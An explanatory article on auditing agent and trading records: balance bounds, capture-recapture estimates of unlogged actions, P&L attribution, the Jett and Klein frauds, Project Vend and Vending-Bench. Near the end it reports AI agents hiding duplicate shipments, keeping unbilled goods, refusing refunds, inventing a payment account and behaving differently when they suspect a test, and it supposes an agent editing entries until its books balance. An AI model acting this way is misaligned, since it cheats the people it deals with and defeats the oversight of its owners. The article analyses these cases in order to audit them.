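| Depreciation to expenses | 1.875 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |

With more accounts, a computer can find these ranges by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that satisfies a set of limits.

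Bounds can also show that an estimate is wrong. The textbook chapter *accounting as a communication channel* (2018) describes a company that collects money from customers, writes off unpaid bills, takes on expenses and pays them later. These four transactions form a loop. The chapter calculates the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which amounts to a prior of zero for every transaction. In that solution, the company collects 55, writes off 60 and takes on expenses of −30. If no amount can be negative, collections must be between 85 and 115, and write-offs and expenses must each be between 0 and 30.

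Limits on stock work in the same way. Suppose the gift shop has no log, but invoices show that it received 60 candles and 20 sets of packaging. A count finds 15 loose candles and five baskets. The agent made at least five baskets, because they are on the shelf, and at most 20, because it had no more packaging. Each basket uses two candles, so between five and 35 of the 45 candles that are no longer loose went somewhere other than into baskets. If sales receipts show that customers bought 15 baskets, the agent made exactly 20, and five candles are unaccounted for.

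Limits can also cap how much activity could have occurred when a balance ends where it started. If the shop's bank balance is the same at the end of a week as at the start, and the bank allows no more than $300 of payments a week, then payments and receipts were equal and neither exceeded $300. The capacity of a shelf that holds 50 candles is less informative, because the agent can fill and empty the shelf repeatedly. But if the supplier delivers only once a day, the shop can't have received more than 250 candles in five days.

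These bounds are only as reliable as the limits they are based on. If the bank enforces a limit, the agent can't spend more than that, but an agent that was only instructed to spend less than $300 could still spend more.

### Estimating unseen events from two logs

Comparing two incomplete logs can give a rough estimate of how many events appear in neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) used a version with three lists to estimate deaths from the conflict in Gaza between October 7, 2023 and June 30, 2024. The estimate was 59,441 deaths (95% confidence interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26% above the official count.

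Suppose the shop's agent keeps one log and its suppliers and customers keep another. The agent's log has 80 entries, the outside log has 60, and 48 events appear in both. The outside log therefore caught 48 of the 80 events in the agent's log, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all events, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. In general,

*estimated total = entries in log A × entries in log B ÷ events in both*

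*= 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100*

The two logs together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different events, so about eight of the estimated 100 are in neither. Nian and colleagues' action coverage uses the total number of events as its denominator, which can't be estimated from a single log. With this estimate, the agent's log covers about 80% of the events.

The formula assumes that both logs cover the same fixed set of events, that every event is equally likely to appear in a given log, that appearing in one log doesn't affect the chance of appearing in the other, and that the auditor matches entries correctly. Matching errors have a large effect. If the auditor fails to recognize eight of the 48 shared events, the estimated total rises from 100 to 120.

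Retries make such errors likely. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failures, distinguishes between sending a request, changing the remote system and achieving the intended business result. A repeated request may not create a second order, so the auditor has to decide whether to count requests, changes or results before comparing the logs.

### When both logs miss the same events

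Suppose the agent also took 50 actions through a script that neither log itemizes. The true total is now 150, but the logs still have 80 and 60 entries with 48 in common, so the formula still gives 100. The overlap shows how well one log records the kinds of events that the other records, so it can't be used to estimate events of a kind that both miss.

Even a partial weakness shared by both logs biases the estimate. If both tend to record large payments and miss small ones, their overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. But if one mostly records purchases and the other mostly records sales, they have few events in common and the estimate is far too high.

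Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on agents' actions. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system while a third kept the true count. Theodoro repeatedly shut down and restarted the software that delivered two activity logs, so both lost records during the same outages. The system's final state served as a third record, but it showed only about 60% of the actions because later ones had overwritten or undone the rest.

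Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were missing from all three records. When Theodoro compared the combined activity logs with the final state, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and the typical error was about four actions. With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only ten of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing problems on the laptop that ran the test. Counting those as failures makes the result for the comparison with the final state 269 of 300.

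The final state was useful because it lost evidence of actions for different reasons than the logs did. An outage doesn't erase a file, and overwriting a file doesn't remove an entry from an activity log. The final state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so the independence assumption was nearly true on average.

The method failed without warning in simulations where its assumption about how logs lose actions was false. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final state couldn't show, the interval barely widened but contained the true count only 18.7% of the time. In another test, an agent took 86% of its actions through a tool that ran many operations from one script, and the logs recorded each script as a single call. The interval contained the true count 75.9% of the time, compared with 94.6% in similar sessions without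 the tool.

More data of the same kind wouldn't expose these failures. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that two models can fit the observed records equally well and give completely different totals. It concludes that researchers shouldn't publish an estimate unless they can justify an assumption about the unseen cases. For an agent's logs, the justification has to come from how the system works, such as which actions bypass a log and which logs share a connection. If a trusted outside system numbers every action, the auditor can read the total from the last number.

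*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two common ways to weaken the independence assumption. An auditor can compare similar events, such as small payments with other small payments, or add more logs and allow some of them to depend on each other. Both methods still require an assumption that the auditor can't test using the records.

An auditor who can only guess how strongly two logs depend on each other can report a range. The odds ratio measures this dependence by comparing the odds that an event is in one log when it is in the other with the odds when it isn't. If the logs are independent, the ratio is 1. For two logs,

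*unseen events = odds ratio × events only in A × events only in B ÷ events in both*

The shop has 32 events only in the agent's log and 12 only in the outside log, so the estimated number of unseen events is 8 times the odds ratio. If the auditor thinks the ratio is between 1 and 2, the estimate is between 8 and 16. In half of Theodoro's runs, the ratio that would have given the correct count was between 0.83 and 1.29, but those logs came from one test system, and a shop's logs could be much more dependent on each other.

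Like action coverage, the estimate counts events regardless of their value. An auditor can use balances to work out the missing events' net value. If the auditor estimates from the logs that about eight events are missing and finds an unexplained loss of $250 in the balances, they can look for roughly eight entries that should add up to that loss.

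## How trading desks explain a profit or loss

A bank's trading desk holds shares, bonds and other assets whose prices change from minute to minute, so a change in its balances doesn't show what its traders did. To find out, the bank calculates the desk's profit or loss every day and divides it among causes such as price changes and new trades, a process called profit-and-loss attribution. A large unexplained remainder may mean that someone recorded a trade wrongly or not at all. Some insurers do the same over longer periods. *Profit and loss attribution* (Flaig and Junike, 2023) notes that European rules require it of insurers that use their own risk models.

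### A day's profit, cause by cause

For a single day,

*profit = price moves + passage of time + new trades + corrections − financing − fees + unexplained remainder*

Corrections change or cancel trades that the desk recorded on earlier days. Financing is the interest on money the desk borrowed to buy its assets. The desk uses its opening and closing positions to measure the profit, and uses its records to calculate every other term except the remainder.

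For shares, two of the terms are simple:

*price moves = shares held overnight × change in closing price*

*new trades = shares bought today × (closing price − price paid)*

A sale counts as a negative purchase. If a desk sells 100 shares at $53 and the price closes at $52, the second formula gives a profit of $100, because the desk avoided the fall.

Options are harder. An option to buy gives its owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date, and it usually loses value as that date approaches. Its value also depends on how much traders expect the share price to swing, a figure known as implied volatility. Traders approximate the change in an option's value with four sensitivities, named after Greek letters or made to sound like them:

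*change in value ≈ delta × price change + ½ × gamma × (price change)² + theta × days passed + vega × change in implied volatility*

Delta is the change in the option's value when the share price rises by $1, and gamma is the resulting change in delta. Theta is the effect of one day passing, and vega is the effect of a one-point rise in implied volatility. Moontower, a website for options traders, compares the sum of these terms with the option's actual profit and treats the difference as error.

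Suppose a desk starts the day with 1,000 shares priced at $50 and an option to buy another 1,000 at $50 within 30 days. At an implied volatility of 30%, a standard pricing formula that ignores interest values the option at $1,715. Per share, delta is 0.517, gamma is 0.093, theta is −0.029 and vega is 0.057. The share closes at $52, and implied volatility rises to 31%.

The desk also buys 500 shares during the day at $51.60. It discovers that it paid $49.50 for 100 shares that it had recorded the day before at $49. Here are the day's figures:

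| Cause | Calculation | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Price moves, shares | 1,000 × $2 | +$2,000 |
| Price moves, option (delta and gamma) | $1,034 + $186 | +$1,220 |
| Implied volatility, option (vega) | 1,000 × 0.057 × 1 | +$57 |
| Passage of time, option (theta) | 1,000 × −0.029 × 1 | −$29 |
| New trades | 500 × ($52 − $51.60) | +$200 |
| Corrections | 100 × ($49 − $49.50) | −$50 |
| Financing | | −$8 |
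| Fees | | −$20 |
| Total explained | | $3,370 |
| Measured change in the desk's position | | $3,285 |
| Unexplained remainder | | −$85 |

The option accounts for $10 of the remainder. The four sensitivities estimate a gain of $1,248, but the full pricing formula puts the option's new value at $2,953, a gain of $1,238. The other $75 needs a different explanation, such as a broker's fee that nobody entered.

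The approximation gets worse as the price change grows. If the share had jumped to $60, the desk would have used the sensitivities to predict a gain of $9,848 on the option, but the option would have gained only $8,317. The desk would then have an unexplained loss of about $1,500, even though it had recorded every trade. For the same reason, the method works for one-day moves but not over a month or three months, according to the Risk.net podcast *Olivier Daviaud on P&L attribution for options*.

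### Profit that no sale has confirmed

Most of the profit in the table is unrealized, because the desk still owns the assets that rose. If it sells its original 1,000 shares the next morning at $52, it realizes a gain of $2,000 on the previous day's price. But that day's attribution shows no profit from the sale, because the desk has already counted the gain.

Unrealized profit can be genuine. A listed share has a public closing price, and the desk could have sold at about that price. But the price of a contract that rarely trades may come from a broker's quote or a formula, and a trader who can influence either can influence the reported profit. A bank that pays bonuses on unrealized profit therefore needs someone other than the trader to check the prices.

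### When two causes interact

Even perfect records can leave an unexplained remainder if two things change at once. Suppose a European desk owns a US share worth $100 when a dollar buys €1.00. The share rises to $120 and the dollar falls to €0.90, so the holding goes from €100 to €108. Changing only the share price would add €20, and changing only the exchange rate would subtract €10. These add up to a gain of €10, which is €2 more than the actual gain, because the fall in the dollar also reduced the value of the $20 rise in the share price.

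The desk can remove this remainder by making the changes one after the other. If the share price changes first, the desk credits €20 to the share and charges €12 to the currency. If the exchange rate changes first, it credits €18 to the share and charges €10 to the currency. Both versions add up to €8, and nothing in the records shows which is right. Flaig and Junike recommend averaging over every possible order, which here gives plus €19 for the share and minus €11 for the currency.

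The methods were tested on market data from 2003 to 2022 for a European investor in a US corporate bond. Changing one cause at a time left an average of 0.3% to 0.4% of the bond's face value unexplained each year, and 2.4% in 2020 with quarterly steps. Making the changes in sequence left nothing unexplained, but in 2022 the share of the result attributed to the exchange rate varied by up to 1.9 percentage points depending on the order.

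The choice of order can even hide a cause. In another of their examples, a European investor buys the S&P 500, an index of US shares, at 880 points and hedges the currency risk on that amount. During 2003 the index rises to 1,110 and the dollar falls from €0.95 to €0.79. If the currency changes first, the hedge offsets it exactly and the currency appears to have had no effect. If it changes second, it costs €36.80, because the hedge didn't cover the gain in the index. The average is a loss of €18.40. (The paper prints a gain of €20.45, which doesn't follow from its own formula and prices.)

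### How large a remainder matters

Many thresholds are a fixed amount, such as $50,000, which is easy to apply. But an unexplained $40,000 would be alarming on a desk that holds only listed shares and might be routine on one that holds complicated options. Nuclear inspectors take a more careful approach because they must decide whether missing uranium or plutonium is a theft or a weighing error.

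The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, defines "material unaccounted for", or MUF, in its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*:

*MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

This is the quantity balance for the shop's candles, rearranged to give the amount missing. For countable items, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other result as a problem to investigate. Bulk material, such as powder, has to be measured, so MUF is normally a little above or below zero even if nobody has taken anything.

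Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its expected measurement error. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and has 117 kg left, so MUF is 3 kg. Each measurement has a random error of 0.2% and a systematic error of 0.2%. (A systematic error repeats, as when a scale always reads too high.) The formula in Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* gives a standard deviation of about 2 kg. Nearly all of it comes from the material received and shipped. The opening and closing stocks are smaller, and their systematic errors largely cancel in the subtraction because a scale that reads too high adds almost the same error to both.

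A plant with no losses would be off by at least 3 kg in either direction about 13% of the time. So the missing 3 kg is weak evidence of theft, though it would be strong evidence if the standard deviation were 0.5 kg. The IAEA expects a relative error of 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 1% at plutonium reprocessing plants, and 25% in separate waste storage.

A trading desk has both kinds of asset. Shares and cash are countable, so the number of shares in the desk's books should exactly match the number at the custodian, the firm that holds them. An option's value, like a weight, is measured with some error, so the desk can judge a remainder there against the usual size of its pricing errors. If the desk pooled the two, it could mistake a missing share for a pricing error.

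Small remainders can also add up. Sandia National Laboratories cites research by Avenhaus and Jaech on losses spread over a long period. At the same false alarm rate, one test of the total for the whole period is more likely to detect such a loss than separate tests of shorter periods. Suppose a desk loses $75 a day to unrecorded fees, while its other errors vary randomly with a standard deviation of $500 a day. On any one day, the loss is hard to distinguish from the other errors. After 250 trading days, it comes to $18,750, while the total of the other errors has a standard deviation of only about $7,900 if they are independent. Daily checks are still useful because they catch sudden losses sooner and show when they happened.

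Checking the remainder against a tolerance, however small, can miss opposite errors because they cancel. If a desk leaves out a trade that gained $900,000 and records a false one that gained $880,000, the remainder is only $20,000. The two errors add up to $1.78 million without regard to sign, but a controller can calculate that total only by examining individual entries. A trader who knows the tolerance can also choose the size of a false entry to keep the remainder below it.

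### The Basel attribution test

Bank regulators have a formal attribution test, but they use it to check whether a desk's risk model leaves out anything important. Banks must hold capital against possible trading losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international banking standards, sets out the test.

The test compares two daily figures over the most recent 250 trading days. One is the profit or loss according to the risk model. The other is the hypothetical profit or loss, which the bank calculates by taking the positions held at the end of the previous day and applying the present day's prices. The bank then calculates two statistics:

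- The Spearman correlation ranks the days from worst to best under each method and measures how well the rankings agree. Identical rankings give 1.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares how often each method gives a result at or below any particular amount. It is the largest gap between those two proportions, so identical distributions give 0.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic |
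|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 |
| Amber | Any result that is neither green nor red | |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 |

With 250 days, a gap of 0.09 corresponds to about 22 days. The two statistics detect different faults. If a model's output is always half the true profit, it ranks the days perfectly, but its distribution is too narrow. The distribution can also be perfect while the correlation is poor, which happens when the model assigns the right amounts to the wrong days.

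A desk in the red zone can't use its own model to set its capital, and a desk in the amber zone must hold extra capital. An earlier version of the test used the mean and variance of the unexplained profit. KPMG (2018) says that this version failed too many desks and that hedged portfolios failed it systematically. A good hedge keeps the desk's total profit small, so even a minor discrepancy can be large relative to it.

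The current test does not check whether the trades are real. The hypothetical figure leaves out new and modified deals, trading during the day, and fees, where a dishonest or mistaken entry would first appear. If a false trade stays in the books overnight, the bank can include it in both calculations, and the two figures will still agree.

### How Kidder, Peabody booked a conversion as a trade

The false profits at Kidder, Peabody, a US securities firm owned by General Electric, came from treating a conversion as a sale. In July 1991 the firm hired Orlando Joseph Jett to trade government bonds. He started badly and received a $5,000 bonus for that year, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2004 ruling, *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett*. Two years later, Kidder named him its Man of the Year and awarded him $9.3 million.

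A US government bond typically pays interest every six months and repays its face value at the end. A dealer can have the Federal Reserve Bank of New York split a bond into as many as 61 separate securities, called strips, each of which entitles its owner to one of those payments. The dealer can also hand in a complete set of strips and get the whole bond back, which traders call a recon. The two forms are worth almost the same, and the only money that changes hands is a small processing fee, so the exchange itself earns nothing.

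Kidder's system recorded a recon as a sale of strips and a purchase of a bond. It also let traders choose a future settlement date, even though the Fed carried out exchanges promptly and didn't accept instructions in advance. A strip pays nothing until it matures, so its price tends to rise over time, and its price for later delivery is higher than its current price. The SEC's earlier decision in the case, *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (1998), explains that the system priced the strips for the future date but the bond for the next day. It immediately counted the difference as profit.

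Suppose a bond and its strips are each worth $100 million today, and the strips will be worth $101 million in 50 days if interest rates don't change. A trader enters a recon dated 50 days ahead. The system records a sale of strips for $101 million and a purchase of a bond for $100 million, and shows a profit of $1 million. Then the market price of the strips rises by $20,000 a day. Since the system treats them as sold but not yet delivered, it records each rise as a loss:

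| Days after entry | Market price of strips | Recorded profit remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.0 million | $1,000,000 |
| 10 | $100.2 million | $800,000 |
| 25 | $100.5 million | $500,000 |
| 40 | $100.8 million | $200,000 |
| 50 | $101.0 million | $0 |

A trader can hide this decay for a while by entering more recons. With one new $100 million recon every day, the total recorded profit rises to $25.5 million by the fiftieth entry and then levels off, because the 50 open entries together lose $1 million a day, the same amount each new entry adds. If the trader stops adding entries, the whole $25.5 million disappears over the next 50 days. To keep reporting a profit, the trader has to make the entries larger or date them further ahead.

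Jett did both. Until November 1992, the system allowed dates up to five business days ahead. An upgrade that month removed the limit, and Jett entered a recon dated 203 days ahead. New exchanges at Kidder grew from about $2 billion in December 1991 to $664 billion in March 1994.

| Period | Reported profit | False profit from exchanges | Real trading and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $32.5 million | $40.4 million | About −$8 million |
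| 1993 | $150.7 million | $198.2 million | −$47.5 million |
| July 1991 to March 1994 | $264 million | $338.7 million | −$74.7 million |

The false profit was larger than the reported profit because it also hid Jett's real losses. Kidder believed it had made about $264 million when it had lost about $75 million.

A trader could cancel a recon with an opposite entry for the same bond, amount and date, which also wiped out any profit remaining on it. Between September 1993 and March 1994, 92% to 97% of the forward exchanges were cancelled this way. They could not all have gone ahead, because by the end of July 1993 Jett's open instructions already called for more of one strip than existed.

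Someone could have found that impossible quantity without knowing how the system set prices, by comparing the open instructions with the amount of each security in existence. Kidder's settlement staff were already having trouble obtaining enough strips in late 1992, so they kept a notebook of upcoming exchanges to help them plan and told traders to cancel exchanges that they couldn't complete.

In March 1994, a manager named David Bernstein noticed that the desk's profits rose with these exchanges, and worked out that each forward recon produced an automatic profit. Jett's supervisor, Edward Cerullo, ordered him to complete or cancel the open exchanges, and more than $300 million of profit disappeared from the books. Kidder fired Jett in April.

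### Jett's defense

Jett argued that the profits were "accelerated", not false. He said that he had bought the strips needed for the recons, so their rise in price would replace the recorded profit as it decayed. In the example above, strips bought for $100 million would be worth $101 million after 50 days. But the firm would have to borrow the $100 million and protect itself against a fall in bond prices. If borrowing cost $600,000 and the protection cost $400,000, the firm would gain nothing. The SEC's expert testified that such costs would use up almost all of the gain. The SEC also pointed out that the system recorded the profit whether or not Kidder ever owned the strips.

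Jett also said that his supervisors knew what he was doing, that Kidder's own system calculated the profits, and that the exchanges appeared in its reports. The judge who heard the witnesses believed the supervisors, who denied having understood the exchanges. The SEC found that Jett had attributed the profits to customer business and to small price differences between bonds and strips. It added that a supervisor's knowledge of the fraud, or even an order to commit it, would not have excused him. In separate settlements, the SEC suspended and fined both Cerullo and his predecessor for failing to supervise Jett.

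In the last months, from September 1993, Kidder wanted to make its balance sheet look smaller, and Jett also argued that his exchanges served that goal. The SEC accepted that managers had asked him to reduce his holdings, but found that his exchanges still produced about $193 million of false profit during that period.

The 1998 judge found that Jett had intended to defraud Kidder but had not broken the securities fraud laws, because the exchanges were not purchases or sales. The SEC overturned the second finding in 2004. It barred Jett from the industry and ordered him to give up $8.21 million in bonuses and pay a $200,000 penalty. In a separate arbitration, two of three arbitrators rejected Kidder's claims for money from Jett. Federal prosecutors did not charge him. Jett also alleged racial discrimination, but the SEC found no evidence of it.

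A check of the unexplained remainder would probably not have exposed the scheme. The same system calculated both the profit and the figures for explaining it, so the two would have agreed. Separate lines for new trades and the passage of time would have been more useful. In the example with one recon a day, the desk's total profit eventually stops changing, but each day the attribution would show a $1 million gain from new trades and a $1 million loss from the passage of time.

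A separate line for conversions would have been even better, since they should produce only a small loss from fees. No Kidder report clearly showed the profit from forward exchanges. The accounting system split each exchange into as many as 62 component trades, and only someone who knew certain internal account numbers could tell that these weren't real trades. Cerullo had staff look into Jett's activities, but they examined whether he was taking too much risk and didn't check whether the profits existed.

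### Macquarie's fictitious trades

Travis Klein, a trader at the London branch of the Australian bank Macquarie, hid losses by inventing trades. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to Klein, managers told him in June 2020 to reduce the risk in his freight contracts after his losses grew. He believed that he couldn't do so within days and didn't want to disappoint them, so he recorded trades that made the risk appear lower. By February 2022, he had recorded 426 fictitious trades. When Macquarie removed them and closed his real positions, it lost about $57.8 million. The FCA fined the bank £13 million.

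Macquarie had several controls that could have caught this. One was a daily comparison of the trades in Macquarie's system with data from the exchanges. Klein's first fictitious trades appeared there as mismatches, which he cleared by canceling the trades. He then began giving his fictitious trades future clearing dates, because the comparison left out trades with such dates. A member of the operations staff had suggested this in June 2020 as a way to avoid mismatches on trades that would reach the exchange later. Klein kept postponing the dates for 19 months.

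A second control compared each trader's estimate of the day's profit with a separate team's figure. The team had to ask about backdated trades only if their net effect exceeded $50,000. Two weeks before his first fictitious trade, Klein asked what the threshold was, and he later entered offsetting trades to stay below it.

On November 23, 2021, he canceled a group of fictitious trades and entered 23 new ones, creating more than $50 million in backdated changes. He blamed an error in the closing date and asked the team to set aside another $579,000 because of a wrong price. After that adjustment, his estimate of $272,000 matched the team's figure, and nobody asked for more detail.

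This editing left evidence. Between June 2020 and December 2021, Klein accounted for 9,269 of the 13,311 cancellations, amendments and backdated entries on his desk, or 70%, though some of these came from genuine trades. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank, supervisors received a weekly report on such changes, with thousands of lines of data and a short summary. Until May 2021, the summary left out the type of trade Klein was inventing. After that, the report included these trades but automatically marked them as explained, on the assumption that the daily comparison with the exchanges had checked them, even though that comparison ignored trades with future dates.

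Klein also falsified at least 46 of the 73 price quotes he supplied to the team that checked valuations. Those prices had a smaller effect, and correcting them cost Macquarie $1.3 million. At Kidder, by contrast, the 1998 decision found no suggestion that Jett had entered inappropriate prices, so checking his prices against market quotes would have found nothing wrong.

The team could have exposed Klein through the corrections line of an attribution if it had added up the changes without letting gains cancel losses. On November 23, that total would have been more than $50 million, on a day with a reported profit of $272,000. A more direct check would have been to match every open trade, whatever its date, with the exchange's records, which contained none of the fictitious trades. Klein was caught when he closed a fictitious trade and reopened it on the same day, which appeared in a routine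 risk report as a breach of a trading limit. He admitted everything at a meeting the next day.

An AI agent allowed to edit its earlier entries could produce the same pattern without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose the gift shop's agent finds that its books don't match the bank statement, and cancels and re-enters orders until they do. The remainder would then be zero, and the owner would see the problem only in the number and size of the corrections.

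## Measuring the results of shops run by AI agents

Since 2025, the AI testing company Andon Labs has had agents run real vending machines, a store and a café, as well as simulated shops. The companies behind these tests have published bank balances, net worth, sales and profits, and which agent did best often depends on the measure.

### Project Vend's first shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. It started with some money and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs secretly acted as the wholesaler, and its staff stocked the shop for an hourly fee.

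An employee's joking request for a tungsten cube started a craze for metal cubes. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, so it priced some below cost. It gave away a cube and a bag of chips and handed out many discount codes. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate made up 99% of its customers.

Anthropic's chart of the shop's "net value" has its steepest drop when Claudius bought a large number of cubes that it was going to sell at a loss. With goods valued at cost, the purchase alone wouldn't have caused a drop, so the chart might count only cash, or it might value the cubes at what customers were going to pay. Anthropic doesn't define net value, and the definition affects when a loss appears. Suppose Claudius bought cubes for $1,000 and later sold them for $800:

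| What the chart counts | Change on purchase | Change on sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | −$1,000 | +$800 | −$200 |
| Cash, and goods at cost | $0 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Cash, and goods at their expected price if below cost | −$200 | $0 | −$200 |

All three versions give the same result once the cubes are gone. But if the experiment had ended with the cubes still in the shop, the result would have been a loss of $1,000, no loss, or a loss of $200, depending on the version.

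Some of Claudius's mistakes wouldn't show up in any of these versions. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Passing up the $85 profit didn't change the shop's cash or goods, so it counts as a loss only against a baseline in which the shop made the sale.

For a time, Claudius also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. If anyone did, the shop lost the goods without being paid.

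### Phase two of Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reported that the business was doing much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and many of its custom products, such as branded clothing, made a decent profit.

By then, Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser, payment links for collecting money before it ordered, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Two more agents had joined, one as chief executive and one to make merchandise. The business had also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and the profit chart combines all the locations.

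These changes overlapped, so we can't tell from the profits how much each one contributed. If profits rose after Claudius got the customer database, the newer model might have been the reason. Anthropic's employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have helped even the original shop. Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most effective changes. That is plausible, since it tended to raise prices. But testing the claim properly would have meant requiring the research at some machines and not others during the same weeks.

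The case of the chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, shows how a partial measure can mislead. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and in both cases the shop gave up the whole price. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, the shop still makes 40 cents after a 20% discount. If it refunds the full price and the customer keeps the drink, it loses $2, which cancels the profit on five discounted sales.

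Anthropic gives no dollar amounts for the discounts or refunds, so their combined effect is unclear. The company suggests that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive, which rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

The agents' own figures weren't fully reliable either. In one message, Seymour Cash gave a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, revenue so far of $2,649.20, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. Revenue was also a poor target for this business, because selling cubes below cost still increases revenue.

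Some of the profit may have depended on equipment that the shop didn't pay for. The merchandise agent made money on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could add logos itself. If the shop's accounts leave out the cost of the machine, they overstate the profit on each engraved cube.

### Two ways to score a vending machine

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs had tested agents in a simulated business. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The agent ordered goods by email, and a simulated helper stocked the machine and collected the cash. They scored each run by its closing net worth:

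*score = cash in hand + cash left in the machine + unsold goods at wholesale cost*

The newer version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, has the same starting money and daily fee but lasts a simulated year. It also has a simpler rule:

*score = money in the bank at the end*

Its instructions tell the agent that unrealized profits don't count. Card payments reach the account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine. The two rules can rank the same agents differently:

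| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the bank | $4,000 | $3,400 |
| Cash left in the machine | $100 | $300 |
| Unsold goods at wholesale cost | $200 | $1,100 |
| Score under the first rule | $4,300 | $4,800 |
| Score under the second rule | $4,000 | $3,400 |

Agent B finishes $500 ahead of Agent A under the first rule and $600 behind under the second. Which agent did more for its owner depends on what the goods are worth. If Agent B's goods are popular drinks that will sell next month, it probably did better. If half of its goods are past their sell-by date and worthless, Agent B's net worth is $4,250, slightly less than Agent A's.

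Neither rule subtracts debts, so a bill like the gift shop's unpaid $200 for advertising wouldn't lower either score.

### What each rule rewards near the end

Under the first rule, an agent can buy goods on the last day without lowering its score, even if nobody will ever want them, because each dollar it spends becomes a dollar of stock. Under the second rule, every purchase lowers the score until a customer pays. To finish with the highest bank balance, an agent should therefore stop reordering as the year ends, cut prices to clear its stock, and empty the machine before the final count.

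Suppose an agent has 100 cans left that cost $1 each, and it can sell them on the last day for 60 cents each. Selling them adds $60 to its bank balance but lowers its net worth by $40 if stock is valued at cost. An owner who plans to keep the machine running would rather sell the cans for $2 each the following week. Scoring the agent by its bank balance makes sense for a business that is about to close, and it avoids having to decide what the stock is worth.

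The results of the first Vending-Bench show how much the choice of measure can matter. Its two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, had five runs each. Seven of the ten runs increased their net worth, but only one finished with more than $500 in cash, and a different run had the highest net worth. In that run, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storage, and the surplus counted in full toward its score.

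A person with no experience of the task also tried it for five hours and finished with a net worth of $844.05, while Sonnet averaged $2,217.93. However, Backlund and Petersson found that the two had about the same amount of cash.

Ranking the shops by number of items sold would have given a different order. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items, compared with the person's 344, but its prices were too low and it finished with only $582.33. Claude 3.5 Haiku sold 23 items and finished with $373.36, ahead of GPT-4o, which sold 258 and finished with $335.46.

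Averages can also hide failed runs. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without selling anything, but its average of $571.85 looks like a small profit on $500.

The runs also lasted different numbers of days, because Backlund and Petersson limited messages rather than days. In its longest run, o3-mini kept going for 222 days and owed $444 in daily fees, while an agent that stopped after 18 days owed $36. Vending-Bench 2 largely avoids this problem by giving every agent a full year unless it goes bankrupt.

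### The latest Vending-Bench 2 results

In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, reported these positions:

| Model | Position | Final bank balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | $16,484.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | $15,514.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12 | $9,628.48 |

The first two differ by about $970, but Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either way for Astra's average, so their order is uncertain. All of them are far below the roughly $63,000 that, according to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn.

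Fable 5.2's result may partly reflect how it behaves when it recognizes a test. It remembered details of the original Vending-Bench paper, and when a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of the low score.

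An agent can also raise its bank balance by not paying what it owes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes and refused most customers' refunds. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused refunds. Suppose a supplier sends a second $50 case of soda by mistake and the agent sells it for $100. The agent's score rises by $100, but if it still owes the supplier for the case, its real gain is $50.

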